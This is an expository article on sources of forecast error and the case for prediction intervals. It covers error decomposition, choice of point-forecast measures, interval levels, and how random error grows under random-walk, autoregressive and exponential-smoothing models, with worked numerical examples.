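# Sources of forecast uncertainty and the case for interval forecasts

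## Forecast errors, point forecasts and interval forecasts

A forecast is a statement about a quantity that nobody has observed yet, such as next June's average temperature or a firm's sales in the coming quarter. Many forecasts use a rule to extend a time series, which is a record of the quantity's past values at regular intervals. These forecasts are nearly always wrong by some amount. How large the error could be depends on chance events, the limits of the forecasters' data, and any misunderstanding of how the series behaves.

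A point forecast is a single number for the future value. Its horizon, written h, is the number of periods between making the forecast and the date it refers to, so a forecast of a yearly series made in 2026 for 2036 has a horizon of ten. The forecast error is the observed value minus the point forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. In the handbook chapter *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) asks forecasters to state both the starting date and the horizon. Errors tend to grow with the horizon under nearly all methods.

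An interval forecast, or prediction interval, is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, called the nominal level. Hitchcock's lecture notes, *STAT 520*, forecast an average temperature of 68.3 degrees for June 1976 in Dubuque, Iowa, with an estimated standard deviation of 3.7 for the noise. Under a normal distribution, 95% of outcomes lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the 95% interval is 68.3 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or 61.05 to 75.55. Its limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, the values below which those shares of possible outcomes lie.

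An interval's probability level applies to one value at one date. Chatfield gives the example of a firm that forecasts sales for each month of the coming year and puts a separate 95% interval around each forecast. The chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. If misses in different months were independent, it would be about 46%.

### A series to forecast

Suppose a yearly series began at 100 and now stands at 200, after 25 yearly changes with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 10. The drift method, one of the simple rules in the University of New Mexico's *The forecasters' toolbox*, adds the average past change to the latest value once for each year ahead. Its forecast for ten years ahead is therefore 200 + 10 × 4 = 240.

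A reader cannot tell from the number 240 how accurate the forecast is. A much steadier series, with the same average change and a standard deviation of 1, would have produced the same forecast.

The 25 changes also show how a prediction interval differs from a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed unknown quantity such as a parameter. Their average, 4, is an estimate of the long-run average change. If the changes are independent, this estimate has a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2, so the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 4 ± 3.9, or roughly 0 to 8. The prediction interval for next year's change is wider because it also includes next year's variation around the long-run average, which has a standard deviation of 10. The variances add to 100 + 4 = 104, so the standard deviation is about 10.2 and the 95% prediction interval is 4 ± 20, or −16 to 24.

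If a manager took the range from 0 to 8 as a forecast of next year's change, the outcome would fall outside it about seven times in ten. More data would make this mistake worse. With 2,500 past changes, the confidence interval would shrink to ±0.4, but the prediction interval would stay close to ±20, because a longer record does not make next year's change less variable. Chatfield notes that some authors call a prediction interval a "confidence interval", but he prefers to keep the terms separate because a future value is still random at the time of the forecast, whereas a parameter is fixed.

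### The three parts of a forecast error

*3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, describes a forecast error as the unpredictable part of an observation, not a mistake. That is true of an ideal forecast, but most real errors also contain a part that a better-informed forecaster could have avoided. It helps to separate the two parts.

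Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out a chain of predictors that leads to a simple identity. Let y be the outcome and ŷ the point forecast. Between them stand two numbers that nobody observes. One is f, the best forecast that anyone could make from the available information with full knowledge of the process behind the series. The other is m, the best forecast that the chosen type of model could give, with ideal values for its parameters. Then

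y − ŷ = (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − ŷ).

The random error is y − f, the model error is f − m and the parameter error is m − ŷ. These three errors sum to y − ŷ for any four numbers, since f and m cancel.

Suppose growth in the example series is about to slow, and a forecaster who knew this would forecast 225. The drift model assumes a constant average change. With unlimited past data, its estimate of that change would settle at 3.5, giving a forecast of 235. With the data available, the estimate is 4 and the forecast is 240. The series ends up at 213. The error of −27 consists of −12 from chance, −10 from the wrong model and −5 from the imprecise estimate, but the forecaster sees only the total. Had the series reached 240, the error would have been zero, because 15 points of good luck would have offset the errors from the model and the estimate.

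Other fields also distinguish parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty. *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance* applies the distinction to quantities such as the future surplus of a pension fund. Draper (1995) describes a model as structural assumptions plus parameters whose meaning depends on those assumptions. He observes that statisticians commonly acknowledge uncertainty about the parameters, but less often about the structure.

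Parameter error and model error together make up systematic error, because many forecasts from one model share them. Imagine a company that applies the estimate of 4 to a hundred similar series whose true average change is 3.5. Every ten-year forecast comes out 5 too high. If the random errors are independent, the standard deviation of their average across the hundred series is a tenth of what it is for one, but the shared 5 stays where it was. (A recession that hit all hundred series at once would survive the averaging too, so independence matters here.)

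Physicists distinguish statistical from systematic error by whether it shrinks as data accumulate. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) therefore counts parameter error from limited data as statistical and keeps "systematic" for errors that would persist with infinite data. Forecasters instead consider whether an error averages out over many forecasts from the same fitted model. Error from an imprecise estimate does not average out, and neither does error from a wrong assumption.

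### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the recent literature distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word. In these terms, random error is aleatoric, and parameter and model error are epistemic.

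The mapping is useful, though people disagree about where the boundary between the terms lies. A common definition makes epistemic uncertainty the kind that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind (2026)* objects that this depends on which data one can get. Some uncertainty remains however many observations one collects from the same source, but a single observation from another source would remove it. Similarly, in the drift example, another fifty years of steady growth would give a precise estimate of the average change but little information about how the series behaves once growth slows. *Position (2025)*, a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a second dispute, over model error. One school counts all the error that remains within a chosen class of models as aleatoric, while another calls it epistemic if a better class would remove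 it. For someone building an interval, it matters more that the interval accounts for this error than which label the error gets.

Both disputes arise because what counts as random depends on the model. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, define residual variation as randomness that the model leaves unexplained, and note that it may come from the phenomenon or from the model's simplifications. Haußmann and colleagues use the standard example of a die roll, where physics determines the result and it is random only for someone who does not track the die's motion. They add that quantum events such as radioactive decay are different, since standard theory offers no finer description that would make them predictable.

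In the example, the yearly changes have a variance of 100. Suppose a measurable influence, such as the price of a raw material, accounts for 36 of it. A model that includes the price leaves a variance of 64, so the "random" standard deviation drops from 10 to 8 even though the series itself hasn't changed.

Some or all of this improvement can be lost. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so some of the variance removed from the random error can return as parameter error. The forecaster must also know the input's future value. In *Prediction in ecology*, Dietze says that an input that explains the past better is worth using only if the gain outweighs the uncertainty added by forecasting it. If nobody can forecast the raw-material price better than by using its long-run average, all 36 units of variance return and there is no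 gain.

### Longer lists of sources

Several authors list four or five sources of error instead of three. Most of the additions are subdivisions of those three, but they cover things a forecaster can easily miss.

The most common addition to the three-part identity is later change in the process being forecast. *Hyndsight's Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog, lists the random term, the parameter estimates, the choice of model for the past, and whether the process that produced the past will continue. Free Range Statistics' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) makes the same distinction and separately lists settings such as the number of past values the model uses. A model can describe 25 years of data correctly and then fail in year 26. In the three-part identity, that failure is model error to the extent that someone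 who knew the process could have foreseen the change. A break that nobody could have foreseen counts as random error, even though the past record may contain nothing like it.

Errors in the data are another source of forecast error. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy (1999)*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, summarises a list of sources by the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry that includes mismeasurement of the economy's current state, which later revisions of official statistics often reveal. If the example series really stands at 197 and not 200, the drift forecast starts 3 too high. The same mistake raises the average change from 3.88 to 4, so the ten-year forecast is 4.2 too high. Dietze shows that the effect of a wrong starting value depends on the system. The atmosphere is unstable, so a small error in the starting state grows exponentially, and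 weather services therefore spend heavily on measuring current conditions. In a system that tends to return to an equilibrium, the same error fades.

Dietze's own list comes from ecology and has five terms: the starting state, outside influences, the parameters, the variation of parameters between places or periods, and process error. It has no term for a wrong model structure. Spiegelhalter (2010) lists future events, parameters and model structure, then the inadequacies that modellers acknowledge and those they do not know about. No formula can quantify the unknown inadequacies, which is a fair reason to list them.

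### Methods, models and residuals

Chatfield distinguishes a forecasting method, which is a rule for computing a point forecast from data, from a model, which is a mathematical and usually approximate representation of reality. The drift method, for example, is three lines of arithmetic. In the model that goes with it, a random walk with drift, each year's value equals the previous year's value plus a constant plus a random shock. People can and do use the arithmetic without believing the model. Chatfield's example is exponential smoothing, which forms each new forecast as a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast. It is optimal under one particular model, but a firm with many products may apply it to all of them without checking whether that model fits any. The firm can still produce point forecasts, but for an interval it also needs either a model that describes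 the shocks or a record of past errors.

Past errors are either residuals or out-of-sample errors. A residual is the difference between an observed value and the fitted value for data used to fit the model. An out-of-sample error is a forecast error on data not used to choose or fit the model. Residuals differ from true forecast errors because fitted values can depend on later observations. The University of New Mexico slides on accuracy illustrate this with the drift method. In their example, the average change of 4 depends on the final value of the series, so the residual for year 5 relies on a number that nobody had until year 25.

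In this simple case the advantage is small. If the drift model is right and the shocks have a true standard deviation of 10, the typical size will be about 9.8 for the residuals and about 10.2 for next year's forecast error. Chatfield describes two other differences that can matter more. Ordinary residuals are errors one step ahead, so they don't directly measure errors ten steps ahead. And if the model is wrong, or the process changes, the residuals may barely show it, because the forecaster chose the model for its fit to those same data. Chatfield reports that when he and Julian Faraway fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline data, the standard deviation of the one-step errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the fitting data. The ratio was larger still for the more complicated networks, which fitted the past better but forecast worse.

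## Deciding whether a single number is enough

The statistician Chris Chatfield made the fullest case for giving a range along with a point forecast. *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (Chatfield, 1993) compared the ways of computing intervals, and the 1998 handbook chapter lists four uses for them: assessing future uncertainty, making different plans for different outcomes within the range, comparing forecasting methods more thoroughly, and exploring scenarios based on different assumptions.

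Intervals also help in comparing methods, which is perhaps their least obvious use. Suppose one method forecasts 240 and another forecasts 250. If both have 95% intervals of ±70, the difference is small relative to the uncertainty, but if both have intervals of ±3, the intervals don't overlap, so at least one will miss the actual value.

Chatfield describes a sales manager who asks for a single "target" figure for demand because they are unwilling or unable to deal with a range. The manager still has to decide how much stock to make. Too much is expensive to hold and too little means lost sales, so the right amount depends on how far demand could differ from the forecast. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, distinguishes a forecast from two other numbers that can be confused with it in such a request, the sales target and the order quantity. For example, a firm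 might forecast demand of 100,000 units, set its sales staff a target of 110,000 to motivate them, and order 120,000 in case demand is high.

### Why intervals were rare

In 1998 Chatfield regretted that most companies did not regularly produce intervals for their internal forecasts, citing a 1987 survey of American firms, and that many economic predictions were still single numbers. He gave eight reasons, most of which concern the difficulty of the work:

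- Textbooks offered little guidance on computing intervals, and some journal papers were misleading or wrong.
- There was no generally accepted method for forecasts that did not come from a fitted probability model.
- The standard formulae were hard or impossible to apply to many large econometric models. If a forecaster adjusted the point forecast by judgement, it was unclear how to adjust the interval to match.
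- Firms often applied one method to many products without modelling each one.
- Several "approximate" formulae were in circulation, but their validity was doubtful.
- Simulation and methods based on past errors looked promising, but few people had tried them.
- Some software produced no intervals, and some used invalid formulae.
- The intervals that people did compute tended to be too narrow, which gave users a reason to distrust them.

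Software has since made forecast intervals much easier to compute. *Choice under uncertainty* points out that modern packages can compute and report them automatically, but it also states, without giving figures, that most firms work with point forecasts. If both statements are right, the difficulty of computing intervals cannot fully explain this, and part of the reason must lie with the people who commission and use forecasts.

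### The argument before and after Chatfield

Weather forecasters had the same argument much earlier. *The Early History of Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) found that some forecasts included odds or probabilities more than 200 years ago. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) says that Cleveland Abbe, who organised the first American forecasting group, called his predictions of 1871 "probabilities". By 1889 the official word was "forecasts". In 1906 W. E. Cooke, a government meteorologist in Australia, developed a numerical scale for his confidence in each prediction, and in 1920 C. Hallenbeck of the US Weather Bureau suggested giving rain a numerical probability.

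As meteorology became more exact, most forecasters increasingly issued single predictions, and the early success of computer models in the 1950s strengthened the habit. In the 1960s, Edward Lorenz showed that forecasting skill has an inherent limit because small starting errors grow. American forecasters began issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. Forecasting centres could not routinely run many forecasts from slightly different starting states until the early 1990s, when computers became fast enough.

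The National Research Council credits Glenn Brier with summarising the case for probabilities in 1944. Brier argued that a forecaster who supplies a single prediction implicitly makes the user's decision. If the sales manager simply produces the forecast amount, for example, the forecaster has set the balance between surplus and shortage, perhaps without knowing what either costs.

In economics, the most persistent critic since Chatfield has been Charles Manski, who uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact findings that rest on assumptions too strong to be credible. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2010) applied the term to predictions of what public policies will do, and *The lure of incredible certitude* (Manski, 2019) examined the incentives behind the practice. His leading example is the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts how proposed laws will affect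 the US federal budget. In 2017 it predicted that a health bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The accompanying letter acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski cites the economist Alan Auerbach's remark that many predictions of the revenue from tax changes could honestly be doubled or halved. Uncertainty of that size would put the health bill's deficit reduction anywhere from about $170 billion to $670 billion.

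Official bodies differ in how much uncertainty they report. The Bank of England publishes its forecasts of economic growth as a fan chart, in which shaded bands show ranges of different probability, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change carefully describes the uncertainty in its reports. Manski found that, as of 2018, the Congressional Budget Office gave no ranges with its predictions for individual bills and US statistical agencies only occasionally published a margin of error.

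There is less evidence on firms. In *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, Raftery (2014) describes forecasts of the whole distribution of sales as common in marketing, which is hard to reconcile with the textbook's statement about most firms. Neither source gives survey figures, so the share of firms that use intervals today is unclear.

### Which single number?

A point forecast summarises a distribution of possible outcomes, which can be done in more than one way. Suppose a shop is equally likely to sell 10, 20, 30, 40 or 150 units of a spare part next month, with the 150 occurring when one large customer restocks. The mean is 50 and the median is 30. The table gives the average error of three forecasts under three common measures.

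| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,500 | 34 | **54%** |
| 30 (median) | 3,000 | **32** | 71% |
| 50 (mean) | **2,600** | 40 | 142% |

Each forecast is best under one measure. For any forecast x, the expected squared error equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance between x and the mean. Here this sum is 2,600 + (50 − x)², which is smallest at x = 50.

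The expected absolute error, by contrast, is smallest at the median. At a forecast of 35, three of the five outcomes lie below and two above. Lowering the forecast by one unit brings it closer to three outcomes and further from two, so the expected error falls, and it keeps falling until the forecast reaches the median.

Percentage errors favour even lower forecasts, because they divide each miss by the outcome. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100%, but a forecast of 50 misses by 400% if the shop sells 10.

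Shortages and surpluses may also have different costs. If each unit of shortage costs nine times as much as each unit of surplus, the number with the lowest expected cost is the 90% quantile, which here is 150. Forecasters who agree about the probabilities could therefore reasonably give a shop owner 20, 30, 50 or 150 as "the forecast".

Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly an undisclosed error measure can distort a contest between forecasters. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. A "statistician" knew the process and forecast its true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error. But the distribution was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean, and the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error, with 0.96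 against 0.97. The pessimist also won on absolute percentage error, and the optimist won when each error was divided by the forecast. When the statistician was told the measure in advance and chose the best forecast for it, his absolute error fell to 0.86.

A firm that judges its forecasters by absolute percentage error rewards them for forecasting low, even if it doesn't intend to. This measure is common in business. Gneiting collected three surveys published between 1995 and 2007 in which 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error and no more than 10% used squared error.

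Gneiting recommends telling forecasters which error measure will be used to evaluate them, or asking them for a specific feature of the distribution, such as the mean or the 90% quantile. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) makes the same recommendation a decade later. If the distribution is symmetric, as in the drift example, the mean and median coincide, which removes part of the ambiguity. A different number would still be needed if forecasting too high and forecasting too low were not equally harmful.

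### When one number is enough

Sometimes the decision depends only on the mean. If the maker of the spare part receives a royalty of $3 for each one the shop sells, its expected monthly income is $3 × 50 = $150, whatever the distribution around 50. If it has hundreds of such contracts, whose sales rise and fall independently, it can budget with the means alone. But if it has only one contract and a loan to repay, it also needs to know that its income will be $120 or less in four months out of five.

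A point forecast also suffices when errors have minor consequences. Raftery, drawing on five forecasting projects, sorts users into types and finds that "low stakes users" don't need probabilities. Someone deciding which jacket to wear can use a single forecast temperature. Most of his other types need more than a point forecast, including people who want to limit the risk of a bad outcome.

Even those people may end up using a single number, if it is the right one. Raftery gives the example of Inuit hunting of bowhead whales, for which the International Whaling Commission sets quotas. The quota must not exceed the number of whales that hunters could take in a year without shrinking the population, and nobody knows that number exactly. Raftery and his colleagues computed a full distribution for it, and the commission's scientists recommended the 5th percentile as the upper limit on the quota.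 Policymakers then largely ignored the rest of the distribution. The 5th percentile was no harder to use than a point forecast, but because it came from the lower tail, nobody could have found it without first estimating the uncertainty.

### Do users want a range?

Many users say they don't need a range. Raftery offers two reasons. First, a range takes more mental effort because the reader has to take in three numbers instead of one. Second, if a decision goes wrong, a manager can more easily blame a forecaster who gave one incorrect number than one who gave a range.

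*Choice under uncertainty* addresses a related complaint, that firms ultimately need a single number because they have to load a container with a particular volume. It replies that this confuses the forecast with the decision. The firm should first choose how much risk of a shortage to accept and then read the volume off the distribution. This answers the practical complaint but not the wish to avoid blame, since some managers would rather leave responsibility for choosing the risk to the forecaster.

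Manski finds little evidence for one defence of false precision, that the public cannot cope with uncertainty. He notes that people differ widely in how they handle it. Raftery reports experiments in which people made better weather-related decisions when they had well-calibrated probabilities. Manski also considers the defence that one number simplifies a decision. He agrees that it does, but points out that the decision may be worse if the number deserves little confidence.

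The third defence, that a shared figure helps people coordinate, seems the strongest. Members of Congress from both parties negotiate over the same budget prediction, and a range might let each side pick the end it prefers. Manski's proposal largely addresses this worry, because the budget office could publish the 10% and 90% quantiles and still mark one point between them for official use.

### Intervals too wide to use or too narrow to trust

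Chatfield concedes that a 95% interval, once widened to a realistic size, may be so "embarrassingly" wide that the user learns little from it except that the future is very uncertain. Even that can be useful, because a manager who learns that demand could be anywhere from half to double the forecast has a reason to rent a warehouse instead of building one. *Choice under uncertainty* adds that values near the centre of the range are usually more likely than values near its ends, which a fan chart shows.

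Chatfield himself makes the opposite and stronger complaint, that published intervals are too narrow. On average, outcomes fall outside 95% intervals more than 5% of the time. A user who trusts such an interval may take risks that a vaguer warning would have discouraged. Leaving the interval out doesn't solve this, because users then guess the uncertainty themselves, and *Choice under uncertainty* cites research showing that people tend to underestimate it. Chatfield advises computing the interval, stating its assumptions in plain words (for instance, that the future will resemble the past), and not trusting it blindly.

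Forecasters often go only partway toward an interval forecast by printing the typical size of past errors beside the point forecast. Clements (2005), in *Interval Forecasts*, calls this a tacit admission that the range of outcomes matters. He warns that past errors may be a poor guide if the variability of the series changes over time, as it does in financial markets.

*Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) argues that probabilities from an imperfect model can mislead users and that forecasters should sometimes issue betting odds instead. Odds can include a safety margin. For example, a bookmaker might offer 4 to 5 on both heads and tails, which implies a probability of about 56% for each and a total above 100%. The excess protects the bookmaker if the coin is slightly biased. Such a margin is an honest way to allow for a faulty model, but someone still has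 to decide how large it should be.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

A deeper objection is that some uncertainty has no measurable probability. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. John Kay and Mervyn King revived the argument in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Kay's article *Spotting a banking crisis is not like predicting the weather* explains that a 10% chance of rain means that it rained in 10% of a set of computer simulations. The figure is right only if the model describes the world correctly and the simulations cover the full range of reasonable assumptions. Weather forecasters can still use such figures because they receive new data every hour and constantly correct their models, which forecasters of banking crises cannot do.

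The columnist Mark Buchanan reports that the economic forecaster Conerly gives no error ranges because he doesn't think he can, and because he thinks they would mislead. Conerly asks who could put a standard error on a prediction of what Donald Trump will do. He describes the uncertainty in words instead, which Buchanan considers sensible.

The objection is convincing for rare or unprecedented events, where nobody can check a stated probability against a long record, but much weaker for monthly sales of a product with ten years of data. It also doesn't favour point forecasts, because someone who cannot say how likely it is that inflation will be between 2% and 4% has no better basis for announcing 3.1%. If probabilities are unavailable, a forecaster can still describe the possibilities in words or, as Manski recommends, report the range that follows from assumptions weak enough to be credible.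 Such a range has no nominal coverage level, but readers can see from it what the evidence can rule out.

### 50%, 80% or 95%?

Those who favour intervals disagree about the level. In the drift example, the point forecast of next year's change is 4, and the standard deviation of the forecast error is about 10.2. With normal errors, the choices are:

| Nominal level | Interval for next year's change |
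|---|---|
| 50% | −3 to 11 |
| 80% | −9 to 17 |
| 90% | −13 to 21 |
| 95% | −16 to 24 |

The econometrician Clive Granger argued in 1996 for 50% intervals because outliers and mistaken assumptions affect them less. In a record of 25 yearly changes, for example, only one or two would normally lie outside the 95% range, so its limits depend heavily on assuming a normal distribution. About twelve would lie outside the 50% range, which gives the forecaster much more data for estimating its limits.

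Chatfield thinks it undesirable to offer an interval that misses half the time. As a compromise, he would use 90%, or perhaps 80%, to avoid problems in the tails of the distribution. Manski's 10% and 90% quantiles also form an 80% interval. Raftery and his colleagues chose 80% for a public weather website because 95% intervals were much wider and might seem less useful, and they received almost no requests for a higher level. *Choice under uncertainty* recommends 80% or 95% and notes that fan charts often show both.

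For a general audience, an 80% interval looks like a sensible default because it is wide enough to serve as a warning and depends less on the extreme tails. For a user concerned with a particular risk, the level should depend on that risk. The whaling commission, for example, needed the 5th percentile but no upper limit.

### Giving the whole distribution

Because users need different quantiles, many statisticians would publish the full distribution instead of an interval. Gneiting holds that forecasts should take this form and that point forecasts are a concession to practical needs. From a distribution, each user can calculate the mean, any quantile, or the chance of passing a threshold that matters to them.

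An interval can also hide how the possible outcomes are distributed. For the spare part, the range from 10 to 150 contains every outcome, but the shop never sells between 41 and 149. Chatfield notes that some models produce distributions with two peaks, where a sensible forecast might be two separate ranges. A shop that knew its sales were split this way would phone its large customer before ordering.

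However, a full distribution is hard to take in, and forecasters know least about its extreme tails. *Choice under uncertainty* therefore suggests using the distribution in calculations where possible and showing people an interval. A computer that reorders stock for 20,000 products can use every quantile, while a manager reviewing one product will probably want two or three.

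## Estimating the random error

The simplest interval forecast allows for random error only. The forecaster fits a model, treats its form and parameters as known exactly, and calculates how far chance alone could move the outcome from the point forecast. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, call this the "plug-in" method, because the forecaster plugs estimates into a formula meant for true values. They expected its intervals to be too narrow, since it ignores the error in the estimates. It is still the usual method for time series, as Free Range Statistics points out.

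Chatfield gives the general formula behind most of these intervals:

point forecast ± z × σₕ

Here σₕ is the standard deviation of the forecast error h periods ahead, and z, which comes from the normal distribution, is 0.67 for a 50% interval, 1.28 for 80%, 1.64 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%. The formula assumes that the point forecast is right on average and that the errors are normally distributed. For one period ahead, the standard deviation of the residuals is a good estimate of σₕ. For longer horizons, estimating σₕ requires a model of how shocks accumulate.

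### How random error grows with the horizon

Let ε be the shock in one period, with standard deviation σ, and suppose that shocks in different periods are independent. For any model, the forecaster can write the future value as a known part plus the shocks still to come. Those shocks make up the forecast error.

In the random walk with drift, the model behind the drift method, let c be the constant yearly change. After h years,

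yₙ₊ₕ = yₙ + hc + εₙ₊₁ + … + εₙ₊ₕ

The point forecast is yₙ + hc, so the error is the sum of h shocks. The variances of these independent shocks add up to hσ², so the error has a standard deviation of σ√h. In the example series σ is 10, so the standard deviation at ten years is 31.6. The 95% interval is 240 ± 1.96 × 31.6, or about 178 to 302.

A first-order autoregression describes a series that tends to return to a fixed mean μ:

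yₜ − μ = φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

If φ is 0.8, then 80% of this year's distance from the mean carries over to next year. Two years ahead, the forecast error contains the second shock in full but only φ times the first. Three years ahead, the first shock has shrunk to φ² of its size. The variance of the error h years ahead is therefore σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + …), with h terms in the sum, and it approaches σ²/(1 − φ²) as h grows. The standard deviation levels off at σ/√(1 − φ²), which is 10/0.6 = 16.7 with σ = 10. This is the ordinary spread of the series around its mean, because today's value barely helps predict the distant future.

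Exponential smoothing lies between these two. Gardner's review *Exponential Smoothing* sets out a model for it in which each observation equals an underlying level plus a shock, and a share α of each shock stays in the level permanently. The forecast error h periods ahead contains the last shock in full and α times each of the h − 1 earlier ones, so its standard deviation is σ√(1 + (h − 1)α²). With σ = 10, α = 0.3 and h = 10, the standard deviation is 10 × √1.81 ≈ 13.5. With α = 1, every shock is permanent and the model becomes a random walk.

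| Periods ahead | Random walk | Autoregression, φ = 0.8 | Exponential smoothing, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

All three models have the same error one period ahead, so a forecaster who checks only next year's forecasts would see no difference between their intervals. In some models the random error doesn't grow with the horizon. Hitchcock's temperature forecast for Dubuque uses a fixed seasonal cycle plus noise. If the noise is independent from month to month, its standard deviation is 3.7 both for next month and for the same month in ten years.

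### The square-root rule

Some writers have recommended estimating the standard deviation h periods ahead by multiplying the one-step standard deviation by √h, whatever the forecasting method. Chatfield warns against this "approximate" formula, which is true only for a random walk, and Gardner calls it the wrong way to compute an interval. For exponential smoothing with α = 0.3 and a one-step standard deviation of 10, the formula gives a standard deviation of 31.6 at ten periods instead of the correct 13.5, so the 95% interval would be ±62 instead of ±26.

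Gardner adds that people have also used the rule for total demand over several periods, such as the time a firm waits for a delivery, and that it is wrong there too. In the smoothing model, a shock that raises the level raises demand in every later period. With these effects included, the standard deviation of total demand over ten months is 79, compared with 31.6 from the rule. The rule therefore gives less than half the correct figure for the ten-month total, although for the same product it gives more than twice the correct figure for the tenth month alone.

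### Skewed errors and heavy tails

Errors are often skewed when a series cannot fall below zero and grows by percentages, as many annual economic series do. Chatfield's remedy is to model the logarithm of the series, compute the interval for the logarithm, and convert its ends back to the original units. The converted interval has the same probability of containing the outcome, because the outcome lies between the converted ends exactly when its logarithm lies between the original ones.

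The example series doubled in 25 years, so its logarithm rose by an average of 0.028 a year. Converted back from logarithms, the ten-year forecast is 264. If the yearly changes in the logarithm have a standard deviation of 0.07, the 95% interval runs from 171 to 407, which is 93 below the forecast and 143 above it. The converted forecast is the median, and the mean is higher, at 270. Chatfield notes that forecasters could correct for this but rarely do. Most of the rise from the earlier forecast of 240 comes from assuming percentage growth, so taking logarithms changes the model as well as the shape of the errors.

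Heavy tails mean that extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Chatfield suggests replacing z with the matching quantile of the past residuals or of a theoretical distribution with heavier tails. The effect on the interval depends on its nominal level. If the shocks follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a distinctly heavy-tailed distribution, and the standard deviation is still 10, the 95% interval for one year ahead is ±18, slightly narrower than the normal ±20, but the 99% interval is ±34 instead of ±26.

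A longer record does not make the errors more normal. *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions* (Wolf and Wunderli, 2015) stresses that the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations are roughly normal, applies to parameter estimates and not to a single future value. But a longer horizon can help. In a random walk, the ten-year error is the sum of ten annual shocks, so its distribution is closer to normal than that of any one shock.

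Gardner once avoided choosing a distribution by using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees that at least 95% of outcomes lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. On data from the M1 competition, a 1982 contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 series, close to 95% of outcomes fell within these very wide limits. The width made up for standard deviations that were too small, because Gardner had computed them from fitted errors, knowing that errors on new data are usually much larger. The result is therefore weaker evidence of heavy tails than it seems.

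### Changing volatility and correlated residuals

The size of the shocks may also change over time. Suppose their standard deviation is 5 in half of all years and 13.2 in the other half. The average variance is still 100, so a forecaster who assumes constant volatility will use ±19.6 every year. In calm years almost no outcomes fall outside that range, but in turbulent years about 14% do. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes an interval with the right probability on average from one with the right probability under current conditions, which is a stronger requirement. GARCH models are designed to meet the stronger requirement by estimating the current variance from the size of recent shocks, so their intervals widen after a turbulent spell.

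Volatility can also depend on the level of the series. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a page of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, describes two versions of each smoothing model, one with errors of constant variance and one with errors proportional to the level. With the same smoothing weights, both give the same point forecasts but different intervals. If the standard deviation of the errors is 5% of the level, it is 10 at a level of 200 and 15 at a seasonal peak of 300. An interval for the peak in December can therefore be wider than one for the following March, even though March is further ahead. *Prediction intervals for exponential smoothing using two new classes of state space models* (Koehler, Hyndman and colleagues, 2005) covers both kinds of error.

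Every derivation above assumed independent shocks, so correlated residuals make the intervals less accurate, especially at long horizons. Suppose the yearly changes in the example have a correlation of 0.3 from one year to the next, so good years tend to follow good years. The ten-year error of the drift forecast then has a standard deviation of 41.6 instead of 31.6, and the interval from 178 to 302 would contain the outcome about 86% of the time. With a correlation of −0.3, the standard deviation would be 24 and the interval would be too wide.

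Chatfield therefore advises forecasters to check that the one-step errors are roughly uncorrelated before using the formulae. This check is weak for a short series. With 25 yearly changes, an estimated correlation has to exceed about 0.39 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so a true correlation of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed. If the correlation is clear, the forecaster can add it to the model. Gardner describes how James Taylor did this for half-hourly electricity demand by fitting a first-order autoregression to the residuals of a smoothing method. This also gave better point forecasts than the standard method.

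### Simulating the future

For many models no formula for σₕ exists, and for others the errors are so far from normal that a standard deviation is not enough. Simulation gets around both problems. For the drift example it works as follows:

1. Start at the latest value, 200.
2. Draw a random shock from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and add it and the average change of 4 to get next year's value.
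3. Repeat from the new value until year ten. The ten values form one possible path.
4. Generate 10,000 such paths.
5. Sort the 10,000 values for year ten. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

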